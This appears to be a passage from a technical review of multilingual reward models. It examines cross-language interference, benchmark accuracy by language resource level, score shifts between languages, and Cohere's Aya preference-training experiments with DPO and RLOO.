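Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov studied the pretraining of language models, not reward models, as did Foroutan and colleagues. A language model learns its languages from scratch during pretraining, whereas a reward model usually inherits them from its base model. A network with seven billion weights is unlikely to run out of capacity on 53,300 preference pairs. Gradients can still conflict, but how often they do may depend on the base model.

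Hoang and colleagues tested whether languages help or interfere with each other by fine-tuning several base models on 1,630 examples translated into eight languages, including Bengali and Swahili. With Llama 3 8B, the gradients of different languages often conflicted throughout training. With Qwen3 8B, which is better at languages other than English, they mostly agreed but occasionally conflicted sharply.

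Some methods reduce conflict without separating the languages. One of them, PCGrad, removes the part of one language's gradient that opposes another's. In the two-weight example, it would change the English direction from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.7). The dot product with the Swahili direction is then zero, so a step on English no longer raises the Swahili loss but still lowers the English loss by 0.49, compared with 0.5 before. Hoang and colleagues applied PCGrad and two similar methods to one block of weights at a time to save memory. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on balanced batches, the best method raised average scores in the training languages by 1.6 points with Llama 3 8B and 1.4 with Qwen3 8B. Qwen gained almost as much despite having far fewer conflicts to resolve, so these methods may also help for some other reason.

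Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *CONGRAD*, come closer to reward modeling because they used preference pairs, although they trained policies with DPO. In each round, the policy wrote and scored its own answers. They compared training on 1,000 prompts in one language with training on 100 prompts in each of ten languages. Pooling the languages did at least as well with a tenth as much data in each. After five rounds, the average win rate against the starting model was 66.1% for the single-language Llama policies and 66.5% for the pooled one. With the smaller Gemma 2B, the best averages were 49.1% for single-language training and 59.5% for pooled training.

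Li and colleagues then kept only the half of the pairs whose gradients best matched a combined direction for all ten languages. This raised the best win rates to 72.6% with Llama and 68.6% with Gemma. They take the increase as evidence of interference, but keeping the pairs with the largest gaps between scores gave 70.6% and 67.7%. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from removing unreliable labels. None of the ten languages was low-resource.

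*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) reports strong transfer in reward models between programming languages such as Python and Java, but these may have more in common than human languages such as Turkish and Swahili.

### Decision models in 14 languages

Decision models are closely related to reward models. Developers fine-tune these language models to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful or which tool to use. Decision models learn from questions with known answers, while most reward models learn from comparisons of free-form text. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, on matching questions in English and 13 other languages.

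All 25 models were most accurate in English. Their average loss relative to English ranged from 1.6 points in Malay to 7.8 in Tamil. The language accounted for 60% of the variance in these losses and the base model for 34%, mostly because particular base models were weak in particular languages. Differences between models with the same base explained only 3%. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Qwen3.8 was already weak in Tamil before fine-tuning, losing 21.4 points compared with 3.9 for Gemma 4.

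Du and colleagues also ran 81 fine-tuning experiments, most with 24,000 training examples. In one set, they replaced part of the English data with examples in another language. The table shows the points lost relative to English. They treat differences below 1.5 points as noise.

| Base model and language | No examples in the language | 2,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, Tamil | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
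| Qwen3.8, Swahili | 11.9 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8, Thai | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.8, Vietnamese | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4, Tamil | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4, Swahili | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

Data in the target language helped mainly where the loss was large, and most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples. At this scale, English accuracy stayed stable even when a third of the English data was displaced. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, likewise reports that target-language data helps more in lower-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu, where transfer from other languages is weaker.

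Tamil also benefited from training data in other languages. When Du and colleagues replaced half of the English data with examples in 11 other languages, none of them Tamil or Swahili, Qwen3.8's loss in Tamil shrank from 19.6 to 16.6 points. But no mixture brought it below about 12 points, three times what Gemma 4 lost without any fine-tuning. Smaller losses are possible, since published models built on Qwen3.5 lost only 4.6 points in Tamil, although their base model lost 16.3. Their developers have not disclosed the training data.

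Training only on English can help or hurt another language, depending on the task. These are Qwen3.8's accuracies in Tamil before and after Du and colleagues added English examples of each task, with no Tamil examples at all:

| Task, tested in Tamil | Without English examples of the task | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.7% | 84.3% |
| Deciding when to call a tool | 70.7% | 91.3% |
| Judging whether a passage is relevant to a query | 93.7% | 67.0% |

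English accuracy on the relevance task changed by less than 3 points, so testing only in English would have missed the drop in Tamil. Adding 2,000 Tamil examples of other tasks brought Tamil accuracy back up only to 72.0%. The cause is unclear, but training a reward model only on English could conceivably weaken a base model's judgment in Tamil in the same way.

### Translated tests understate the gap

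Du and colleagues' comparison of translations affects how to interpret many multilingual results. They gave all 25 models the same questions in English, in an existing human translation, and in a new translation by a language model. The questions came from Belebele, which tests reading comprehension, and XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
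|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. For Tamil reading comprehension, the gap to English shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. Du and colleagues suggest that language models stay closer to the English wording when they translate, which makes the questions easier for other models. Some of the human translations may also contain mistakes, which would make the gap to English look too large. The comparison covers only two tests and one translator, but reward model benchmarks also often rely on machine translation. A small gap between English and Korean on such a benchmark may not hold for text that Koreans write themselves.

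### What separate reward models would remove

Separate reward models would eliminate gradient conflict between languages, because no weight would receive gradients from more than one language. Each language would also have a whole network to itself, though capacity is probably not the bottleneck when the base model is large. But a Tamil reward model could no longer benefit from English examples as Tamil mathematics did.

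Separate reward models would not fix a shortage of examples, and the Swahili model would have no German or English pairs to compensate. They would not fix poor labels either, although poor labels in one language would no longer affect the others. If the only problem is that the training batches contain too much English and too little Swahili, changing the sampling is much easier.

Separate training also wouldn't fix a weak base model. A Tamil reward model built on Qwen3.8 would start with the same poor Tamil as a shared one, so the developer should probably compare base models before deciding how to divide the data. Measuring the gradients on a few hundred pairs from each language also takes little compute. If the gradients from different languages rarely conflict, separate models would have little interference to remove.

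## How accuracy varies with the resources a language has

Most of the evidence on how well reward models work outside English comes from one benchmark, *M-REWARDBENCH*. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested 23 models on 2,870 preference pairs translated from English into 23 languages. The language count seems to include Chinese twice, once for each script. Half of the pairs are about mathematics and code, a quarter are about safety, and the rest are chat, some chosen to be hard to judge.

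Google Translate produced the translations, though later papers disagree about this, and Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional human work. People then checked the output and removed pairs with several translation errors, along with pairs that make sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample and agreed with the original labels on 80% to 87% of pairs. After the clean-up, agreement was 94% to 98%. Part of the rise came from discussing the disputed safety pairs with the annotators, who had sometimes preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal.

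A separate set of 800 pairs of translations between English and German or Chinese tests whether a model picks the translation that people rated higher. When the ratings were close, the four conventional reward models in the study picked the better translation in 55% to 67% of German cases and 68% to 82% of Chinese ones.

### Reward models and judges

The 23 models are of three types: conventional reward models that output a score, language models that judge in words, and policies trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores. On average, the judges were 3 points less accurate in the other languages than in English, and the other two types were more than 8 points less accurate. The largest drop was 6 points among the judges and more than 13 points in each of the other two types.

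The table gives the four conventional reward models and two of the judges.

| Model | Average outside English | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 83.5% | Persian, 81.9% | French, 85.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B (judge) | 76.6% | Korean, 74.3% | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8% |
| URM, on Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | Hebrew, 64.0% | Spanish, 79.8% |
| BTRM, on Qwen 2 7B | 70.5% | Greek, 60.5% | Portuguese, 75.5% |
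| Eurus RM 7B | 67.3% | Greek, 58.4% | Spanish, 74.0% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | 66.9% | Hindi, 56.3% | Portuguese, 75.2% |

Gemma 2 9B and URM are about equally large and have almost the same average accuracy, but Gemma's accuracy varies by 3.5 points across languages and URM's by almost 16, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The two also have different base models, which may matter as much as how they produce their verdicts.

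The reward models lost the most accuracy in ordinary chat, where URM fell by 21 points and BTRM by 10. The best judges all lost less than 3 points there. Hong and colleagues' English reward models had the same weakness on Chinese chat.

### Resource level, script and family

Gureja and colleagues sorted the languages by a scale that runs from 0 to 5 according to how much text and labelled data exist. They found that accuracy rises with resources. Their averages include judges and DPO policies, but their full results also allow the calculation for the four conventional reward models alone:

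| Resource class | Languages | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | French, German, Japanese, Spanish | 73.4% | Japanese 69.0%, Spanish 76.0% |
| 4 | Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Persian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Turkish, Vietnamese | 70.3% | Hindi 63.1%, Portuguese 75.6% |
| 3 | Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Indonesian, Romanian, Ukrainian | 67.8% | Greek 62.3%, Indonesian 71.6% |

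Accuracy tends to rise with a language's resource class, but it differs more within classes than between them. Hindi and Portuguese, both in class 4, are 12.5 points apart, and Indonesian, in class 3, has higher accuracy than Japanese, in class 5.

Script separates the languages slightly better. Those written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet average 72.5%, and the others 66.1%. It's hard to know whether script itself causes the gap, because languages that share an alphabet with English also tend to share vocabulary with it, and many have a lot of text on the web.

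Language family is less informative than it looks. Gureja and colleagues report about 67.5% for Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan languages and 62.5% for Turkic and Afro-Asiatic ones. But Turkish is the only Turkic language in the benchmark and Chinese the only Sino-Tibetan one. Persian and Hindi are Indo-European, and Persian has the lowest average of all when every model counts, at about 64%. (The paper's text names Arabic as the lowest, at 62.8%, which doesn't match its own table.)

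Some of the gap to English comes from the translations. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower with NLLB, a weaker translation system, than with Google Translate. But Du and colleagues found that translation by a language model can make test questions easier, so translation could bias accuracy up or down.

### How often the choice changes

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still get different pairs right. To measure this, Gureja and colleagues compared each model's choices in English with its choices on the same pairs in other languages. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if the choices always match and 0 if they match no more often than by chance. No model reached 1, and more accurate models were not always more consistent. For example, Llama 3 70B was less accurate than Gemma 2 9B but changed its choices less. Most of the disagreements were in chat rather than in safety or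 reasoning, where one answer is more clearly right.

They do not give the share of choices that changed, but accuracy figures put limits on it. In a later test by Zhou and colleagues, URM was right on 97% of chat pairs in English and 56% in Hebrew, so its choice must have changed on at least 41% of the pairs. The share could be at most 47%, if URM never got the same pair wrong in both languages. Hebrew is an extreme case; in Russian, where URM was right on 92% of the chat pairs, the limits are 5% and 11%.

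### Accuracy in 2026

Newer reward models score much higher on this benchmark. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a multilingual base model trained on English preferences, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a judge. The table compares both with URM, the best conventional reward model of 2024 on this benchmark.

| Language | URM | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3.6 (judge) |
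|---|---|---|---|
| German | 79.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| French | 76.9% | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| Italian | 78.3% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| Dutch | 78.0% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| Spanish | 79.8% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Portuguese | 79.4% | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Average of all languages | 76.2% | 88.2% | 90.8% |

The six languages listed are all well-resourced and European. The overall average implies that Skywork-Reward-V2 scores about 87.3% in the remaining languages, 3.4 points less than in these six. The same calculation for URM gives a gap of 3.3 points. Skywork-Reward-V2, the newer reward model, is therefore 12 points more accurate than URM but no more consistent across languages. For the Qwen3.6 judge, the gap is 0.6 points.

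Zhang and colleagues also used the Skywork reward model in four languages that the benchmark doesn't cover: Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. A nine-billion-parameter policy, EuroLLM, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model's scores determined which two became a pair for DPO. The trained policy beat the starting one in all four languages, with Qwen3.6 as judge. This suggests that English preferences can be useful even for Maltese, but the evidence is indirect because nobody measured the reward model's accuracy in these languages. A Qwen judge may also share biases with a reward model built on Qwen.

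### Higher scores for the same answer

Zhou and colleagues found higher scores in languages with less text when they tested 100 answers from each of the benchmark's four main categories. Four reward models scored every answer in English and 22 other languages, which gave 9,200 scores per model.

On a scale standardized within each model, average scores ran from +0.54 in Greek to −0.54 in English. Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi were also near the top, and French, Spanish and Chinese near the bottom. Indonesian was an exception, with an average as low as that of Chinese. Four language models that graded the answers from 1 to 5 showed a similar shift, from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi.

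The quality of an answer still affects its score far more than its language does. Language accounted for between 1% and 17% of the variation in scores, depending on the reward model and category, and for less than 6% in three of the four models. But differences of that size have a large effect when many answers score close to a cutoff. With a single cutoff at the median score, the share of answers that passed differed by an average of 33 percentage points between the most leniently and most strictly scored languages.

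All of these were the worse answers from their pairs, so the results fit at least two explanations. A reward model that understands Hindi poorly might give all Hindi answers higher scores. Or it might pull every score towards the middle, so that bad answers score higher than in English and good ones lower. That would shrink the gaps between good and bad answers and give reinforcement learning a weaker signal in Hindi. The scores did vary less in Hindi, Persian and Turkish than in English, which fits the second explanation. Scoring the better answers too would help show which explanation is right.

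Zhou and colleagues suggest that reward models give higher scores when they are uncertain. When results are averaged over all models and categories, languages whose text the base models found harder to predict got higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.81). But within a single model and category, the correlation averaged only 0.38 and was sometimes negative. Harder-to-predict answers also often scored lower than other answers in the same language, so uncertainty is at best part of the explanation.

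The shift in scores between languages may be small among well-resourced European languages. When Zhang and colleagues scored EuroLLM's answers in English and six other such languages, the averages differed by at most 0.9 points, while scores within a language typically varied by about 6. But EuroLLM wrote new answers in each language, so the averages could also have been close if its answers were worse in some languages but scored more generously.

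### One reward model, several scales

Suppose a reward model scores equivalent answers like this:

| Answer | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 5 |
| Mediocre | 1 | 3 |
| Bad | −1 | 1 |

The reward model's accuracy is 100% in both languages because it ranks every pair within a language correctly. But a score cutoff of 2 lets through only the good answer in English, while in Hindi it also lets through the mediocre one. If a developer compares scores across languages, the mediocre Hindi answer ties with the good English one.

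Sharing one reward model therefore does not guarantee that scores in different languages are on the same scale, which weakens an argument for sharing. Separate reward models may well differ more, but Zhou and colleagues did not test any. Their results also provide little evidence about reward models trained on preferences pooled across languages. They call their four reward models multilingual, but Zhang and colleagues point out that open reward models are usually multilingual base models trained on English preference data.

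A developer can correct for much of the shift by subtracting each language's average score. This reduced the average difference in pass rates from 33 points to 12. With only 100 answers per language in each category, some of the remaining difference was probably due to chance.

But the correction works only if the developer can identify the language of every prompt. Zhou and colleagues surrounded Hindi safety prompts with English text, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the results as English. Under the English cutoff, 75% of the answers passed, whereas 50% would have passed under a cutoff set for either language on its own.

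### Languages below the benchmark's range

M-RewardBench has no languages from sub-Saharan Africa and only Hindi from India. Results for lower-resource languages are much worse.

In an early test, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained a shared reward model from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences in English and machine translations into nine other languages, with similar amounts of data for each. They report accuracy only as averages for two groups:

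| Languages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French | 63.3% |
| Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian, Urdu | 49.4% |

In the second group, the reward model did no better than guessing, although it had been trained on those languages. A technique for strengthening reward models raised accuracy to 65.9% in the first group but left it at 49.9% in the second. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which was trained on little text in these languages. Their explanation is plausible, but bad translations could have the same effect. The translation system was small, and preference pairs that make no sense in a language such as Kamba are useless for training or testing.

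*Relic* reports similar results for newer reward models in four Indian languages. Its researchers translated three English preference datasets, reviewed the translations by hand, and tested two open reward models built on Llama 3. They also tried in-context examples, which means putting labelled examples in front of the prompt without changing the reward model's weights. Averaged over the three datasets and both reward models, accuracy was:

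| Language | No examples | Random examples | Examples chosen by *Relic*'s method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 52.6% | 52.4% | 63.5% |
| Santali | 52.0% | 51.0% | 64.9% |
| Manipuri | 51.2% | 51.2% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 54.9% | 52.3% | 68.7% |

Without examples, the averages are close to chance, but some individual results are clearly below it. On safety pairs in Santali, the larger reward model was right only 43.8% of the time. With 700 test pairs, that is unlikely to be bad luck. The model was probably relying on some feature, perhaps length or particular words, that happened to favor the unsafe answers.

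The method trains a small network, called a retriever, to select examples from higher-resource Indian languages such as Hindi and Bengali. It raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points, but most of the gain did not come from the high-resource languages. On the safety dataset, the larger reward model averaged 52.1% with no examples. Retrieving only target-language examples raised this to 64.3%, and adding the high-resource examples raised it to 68.1%, so the high-resource examples contributed about 4 of the 16 points. Santali gained 7 points from them, and the other three languages gained 2 to 3.

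These gains also depended on 1,000 labelled examples in the target language, which the researchers used to train the retriever. The retriever learns to pick examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower the scores of bad ones, and at test time it picks separately for each answer in a pair. It could therefore learn to recognize good Bodo answers by itself and choose examples that raise their scores. If so, part of the improvement came from training the retriever on Bodo labels, not from the reward model learning to judge Bodo with the help of Hindi.

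### Which languages have a direct comparison

Most of these studies test existing reward models in one language after another. They can show that a reward model is less accurate in Hindi than in Spanish, but not whether a separate Hindi reward model would do better. That takes an experiment that trains both kinds on the same preferences, and few languages have one:

| Resource level | Languages | Reward models compared on matching data |
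|---|---|---|
| High | German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese | Language-specific, English-only and shared, on mathematics |
| High and middle | Spanish, Italian, Chinese, Korean, Thai | Language-specific and English-only, on general preferences |
| Middle | Greek, Hebrew, Indonesian, Romanian, Ukrainian | None |
| Low | Swahili | Language-specific, English-only and shared, on mathematics |
| Lowest | Bodo, Santali, Manipuri, Kamba, Igbo | None |

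On mathematics, the shared model may have had more data. For general preferences, no language in the table has a comparison of all three arrangements. Basque has a partial comparison, but it uses judges that answer in words.

Shen and colleagues ran preference training in Kamba alone as well as with a shared reward model, but they do not report how accurate the Kamba-only reward model was, so its accuracy cannot be compared with the shared model's. The data behind *Relic* would also allow a comparison of separate and shared reward models, since it includes labelled examples in four low-resource languages and nine higher-resource ones. The researchers used this data to choose examples for existing reward models and did not train new ones.

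## What Cohere's Aya models show

Aya is a series of open multilingual models from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Dang and colleagues used a single reward model to train one of them, Aya 23 8B, in the 23 languages that M-RewardBench covers.

Aya 23 8B has eight billion parameters. Cohere had fine-tuned it on instructions in all 23 languages but had given it no preference training, so it was a clean starting point for measuring what preference training adds.

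### Translated answers against direct ones

Dang and colleagues took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared ChatGPT conversations, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Two Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command, which is mainly good at English, answered in English, and a translation system put its answer into the target language. Command R+, which Cohere trained to be multilingual, answered in the target language directly. The reward model then ranked the two answers.

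The reward model ranked the translated answer worse 91% of the time. Dang and colleagues wanted something like this, to steer the policy away from translationese, but it means the labels mostly reflect which answer was a translation. A rule that always preferred Command R+ outside English would have matched about 91% of the labels without a reward model.

It isn't clear how much of this preference is due to translation, because Command R+ may also have written better answers than Command before any translation.

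### How good the reward model was

Cohere has not released the reward model. Dang and colleagues call it multilingual but don't describe its preference data. Cohere could have trained it on preferences in many languages, or trained a multilingual base model on English preferences, as developers of most open reward models do. One reward model scored every language, but it may not have learned from preferences in all of them.

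In English, it scored 88.2% on RewardBench, fourth on the leaderboard at the time. For the other languages, Dang and colleagues measured how often it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about answers from Command and Command R+, using 512 examples per language:

| Language | Agreement with GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 91.0% |
| Vietnamese | 88.7% |
| English | 87.9% |
| German | 85.5% |
| Turkish | 84.4% |
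| Average of 23 languages | 87.3% |

These figures are high, and English doesn't stand out. But the comparisons may have been easy. If the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo each independently chose the direct answer 91% of the time, they would still agree on 84% of the pairs (0.91² + 0.09² ≈ 0.84). A shared tendency to score translated text lower could therefore account for most of the agreement outside English. Dang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the direct answers, so this can't be checked. They also report no comparison with human preferences in any of the 23 languages.

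### How RLOO works

Dang and colleagues trained some policies with DPO, which used the labelled pairs, and others with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy generates new answers throughout training.

For each prompt $x$, the policy writes $k$ answers, and the reward model scores them. RLOO then changes the policy's weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R_i-\bar{R}_{-i}\right]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

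where $R_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $y_i$, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average of the same quantity over the other answers. Leaving the answer itself out of that average gives the method its name. The gradient after the brackets is the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely. An answer that beats the average of the others becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

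Dang and colleagues used two answers per prompt. If the answers score 3 and 1, the values in brackets are +2 and −2, so training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the second with equal weight.

PPO, the algorithm Okapi used, needs an additional network called a critic to estimate the expected score. RLOO saves memory by using the other answers' scores for that estimate, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains. *Back to Basics* (2024), which shares several researchers with the Aya study, introduced RLOO to preference training. It reports that RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on every dataset and model tested, and was less sensitive to noisy rewards than RAFT, another method that samples several answers.

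The RLOO results are much better evidence than the DPO results that the reward model's scores were useful outside English. With DPO, the reward model contributed only the labels, which mostly tracked translation. RLOO used only the dataset's prompts, not the answers from Command and Command R+, so the reward model had to tell apart two answers that the policy had written.

### Training the policy in more languages

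The tests used 200 instructions from Dolly, a set of everyday requests, translated into all 23 languages. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Aya 23 8B. A comparison could end in a tie, so the table also gives wins minus losses, in percentage points. All results are averages over the languages.

| Policy's training data | DPO: wins | DPO: wins minus losses | RLOO: wins | RLOO: wins minus losses |
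|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% | +2.7 | 46.4% | +7.5 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | 43.8% | +4.7 | 54.4% | +18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 47.0% | +9.9 | 54.0% | +16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 50.2% | +11.2 | 53.4% | +16.4 |

The five languages were English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 prompts each. When 23 languages shared 50,000 prompts, each had only about 2,200.

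Every policy outperformed Aya 23, and RLOO did better than DPO with every mixture. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the two five-language policies, it chose the RLOO answer 51.4% of the time and the DPO answer 38.8%.

For RLOO, going from one language to five made a large difference on these prompts, but increasing that to 23 made none. In a separate test on summarizing news articles in 15 languages, RLOO's win rate with 50,000 prompts kept rising, from 58.0% with English alone to 65.1% with five languages and 70.7% with 23. DPO's barely changed, at 52.5%, 50.5% and 53.0%.

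Longer answers probably don't explain RLOO's success in summarization. Its best policy averaged 171 tokens per summary, compared with 138 for Aya 23. The best DPO policy averaged 234 tokens but won less often.

The training had little effect on other abilities. Average scores on a multilingual version of MMLU moved by at most 0.3 points. Average scores on grade-school mathematics fell from 36.6% to 36.1% with DPO and to 35.1% with RLOO.

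### Languages the policy had not trained in

Some of the improvement carried over to languages that were not in the policy's preference training:

| Policy's training data | Languages tested | DPO: wins | DPO: wins minus losses | RLOO: wins | RLOO: wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 22 others | 42.9% | +2.0 | 46.3% | +7.3 |
| Five languages | 18 others | 43.3% | +3.8 | 54.9% | +19.4 |

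After RLOO training on five languages, the model did at least as well in the 18 languages left out, with an average win rate of 54.9% compared with about 52.6% in the five. The second figure is inferred from the averages for the 18 languages and for all 23. The policy apparently learned something from the reward model that was not specific to one language. It may have learned something like giving fuller or better organized answers, which would transfer easily.

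Aya 23 had already been trained on all of these languages in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. "Unseen" here means only that the language was missing from preference training, so the result is not evidence that the same transfer would occur for a language that the policy has barely been trained on.

Under RLOO, training on English alone did much worse than training on five languages, which is harder to explain. Dang and colleagues conclude that multilingual data increases transfer. That may be right, but the English-only policy was also weak in English. It won 47.5% of English comparisons, while the five-language policy won 55.5% with a fifth as many English prompts. Dang and colleagues seem to have done only one training run per mixture, so the English-only run may just have gone badly.

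### Did other languages hurt English?

The English results seem to show DPO suffering as languages are added:

| Policy's training data | English prompts | DPO: English wins | RLOO: English wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 52.0% | 47.5% |
| Five languages | 10,000 | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| 23 languages | about 2,200 | 44.5% | 53.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 10,000 | 57.5% | 53.0% |

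With 50,000 prompts in total, DPO's win rate in English fell from 52.0% to 44.5% as the number of languages rose to 23, while RLOO's rose from 47.5% to 53.0%. Dang and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO is more prone to negative interference.

The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation for the lower English score, a shortage of English examples. When each of the 23 languages had 10,000 prompts, DPO reached 57.5% in English, its best result. The other languages were all still included, with far more data than before, so their presence can't explain the lower score.

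These differences are also small for a test with 200 prompts. DPO's fall was 15 prompts and RLOO's rise was 11, while the margin of error on each win rate is about 7 points. The English results are therefore weak evidence for either interference or transfer.

### Gains by resource level

Dang and colleagues reported results for each language from the two 230,000-prompt runs. RLOO won more often than it lost in all 23 languages, by margins of 7 points in French to 36 in Hindi. DPO did so in every language except Spanish, where it lost by 10.5 points.

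The next table groups these margins by the resource classes that Gureja and colleagues used for the same languages. English is left out.

| Resource class | DPO: wins minus losses | RLOO: wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (French, German, Japanese, Spanish) | +6.3 | +18.0 |
| 4 (12 languages, including Hindi, Korean and Turkish) | +10.9 | +17.2 |
| 3 (Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Indonesian, Romanian, Ukrainian) | +12.8 | +13.5 |

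RLOO's gains are slightly smaller in languages with fewer resources, and DPO's are larger, but each language's margin is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so both trends are weak evidence. The reward model was at least good enough to improve answers in languages such as Greek and Hebrew, where the open reward models of 2024 were often inaccurate. No language in the study has as few resources as Swahili.

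Comparisons with other companies' models provide less evidence about preference training, although the results look more impressive. The policy trained with RLOO on 230,000 prompts beat Llama 3 8B in an average of 72.4% of comparisons across languages, but Aya 23 had already won 66.6% before any preference training. In English, the trained policy did worse than Llama 3, winning 37.5% of comparisons and losing 59.0%.

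### The largest run got worse

More data helped DPO but not RLOO. The RLOO run with 230,000 prompts got significantly worse after half a pass through the data, so its results above come from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). In all the other runs, the policy was best at the end of training, after two passes.

Dang and colleagues suggest over-optimization as a possible cause. They reason that a reward model is likely to have weak spots in some languages, just as language models are easier to trick into unsafe answers in low-resource languages. Training on more languages and more prompts gives the policy more chances to find these weak spots.

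The number of languages can't be the whole explanation, because the 50,000-prompt run also used all 23 and did not get worse. The larger run may have deteriorated simply because it trained for longer. It began to get worse after half a pass through its 230,000 prompts, or 115,000 prompts. The smaller runs stopped at about that point, after two passes through 50,000 prompts, and might also have deteriorated if they had continued.

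The penalty for drifting from the starting model was also weak, with $\beta$ set to 0.01, a fifth of Okapi's value. This left a lot of room to exploit small errors in the reward model. Dang and colleagues don't report two things that would help confirm over-optimization: whether the reward model's scores kept rising while the win rate fell, and which languages deteriorated first.

### The reward model never changed

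The study shows that one shared reward model can support preference training in 23 languages, and that a policy gains from training in several of them. It does not compare shared with separate reward models, because every policy learned from the same one.

The English-only rows are results for a policy trained on English prompts with a reward model that could also score the other 22 languages, so they are not results for an English-only reward model.

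Dang and colleagues blur this distinction when they discuss the summarization study by Wu and colleagues. They object that Wu and colleagues did not train on several source languages, which they say their own results show to be crucial. But the source languages in that study were the reward model's, while the Aya experiments varied the policy's. (Wu and colleagues had in fact tried one bilingual reward model, trained on English and German.)

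DPO is a partial exception, since a policy trained with it can also serve as a reward model. Training on the three DPO mixtures therefore produced implicit reward models covering one, five and 23 languages. Testing their accuracy would have compared English-only and multilingual reward models trained on matched amounts of data, but Dang and colleagues evaluated them only as policies.

A direct test would keep the policy's 50,000 prompts fixed and repeat the RLOO run with different reward models. Training those reward models would require preference data in each language, which the Aya study didn't need.

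### Aya Expanse: one reward model at three stages

In December 2024, Cohere described the next generation of models. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Expanse*, report on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters that cover the same 23 languages. An internal reward model had a larger role than before:

1. **Choosing answers to imitate.** Cohere trained a pool of models for different groups of languages. Each one answered every prompt, and the answer with the highest score went into the supervised fine-tuning data. Cohere calls this data arbitrage.
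2. **Building the first preference pairs.** The highest- and lowest-scoring answers from the pool became pairs for a round of DPO.
3. **Ranking the policy's own answers.** The policy wrote several new answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Cohere repeated this three times.

Dang, Singh and colleagues report that the second and third stages worked better together than either did alone, but they give no figures. More than three rounds brought little further improvement and sometimes led the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

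All three stages compare answers to the same prompt, so constant offsets between languages would rarely matter.

Cohere also merged models throughout the process by taking a weighted average of their parameters. It trained separate checkpoints on different language families, with English, Spanish and French included in every group, and then combined them. Dang, Singh and colleagues write that training one checkpoint per language would have given up much of the benefit of transfer between languages. They publish no experiment to support this claim, which is about policies rather than reward models. Nothing in their paper suggests that Cohere also divided the reward model by language family.

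Cohere tracked the 8B model's progress on 500 difficult prompts, translated into the other languages. The table gives the model's average win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Stage | Win rate against Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B, the previous generation | 39.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 48.2% |
| After merging | 53.3% |
| After all preference training | 60.4% |

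The largest gain came from supervised fine-tuning, where the reward model chose the training answers. But Aya Expanse is built on a newer series of Cohere models, so some of that gain may come from a better base model. The 7.1-point gain from preference training also includes the effect of some model merging, which Cohere repeated in every round.

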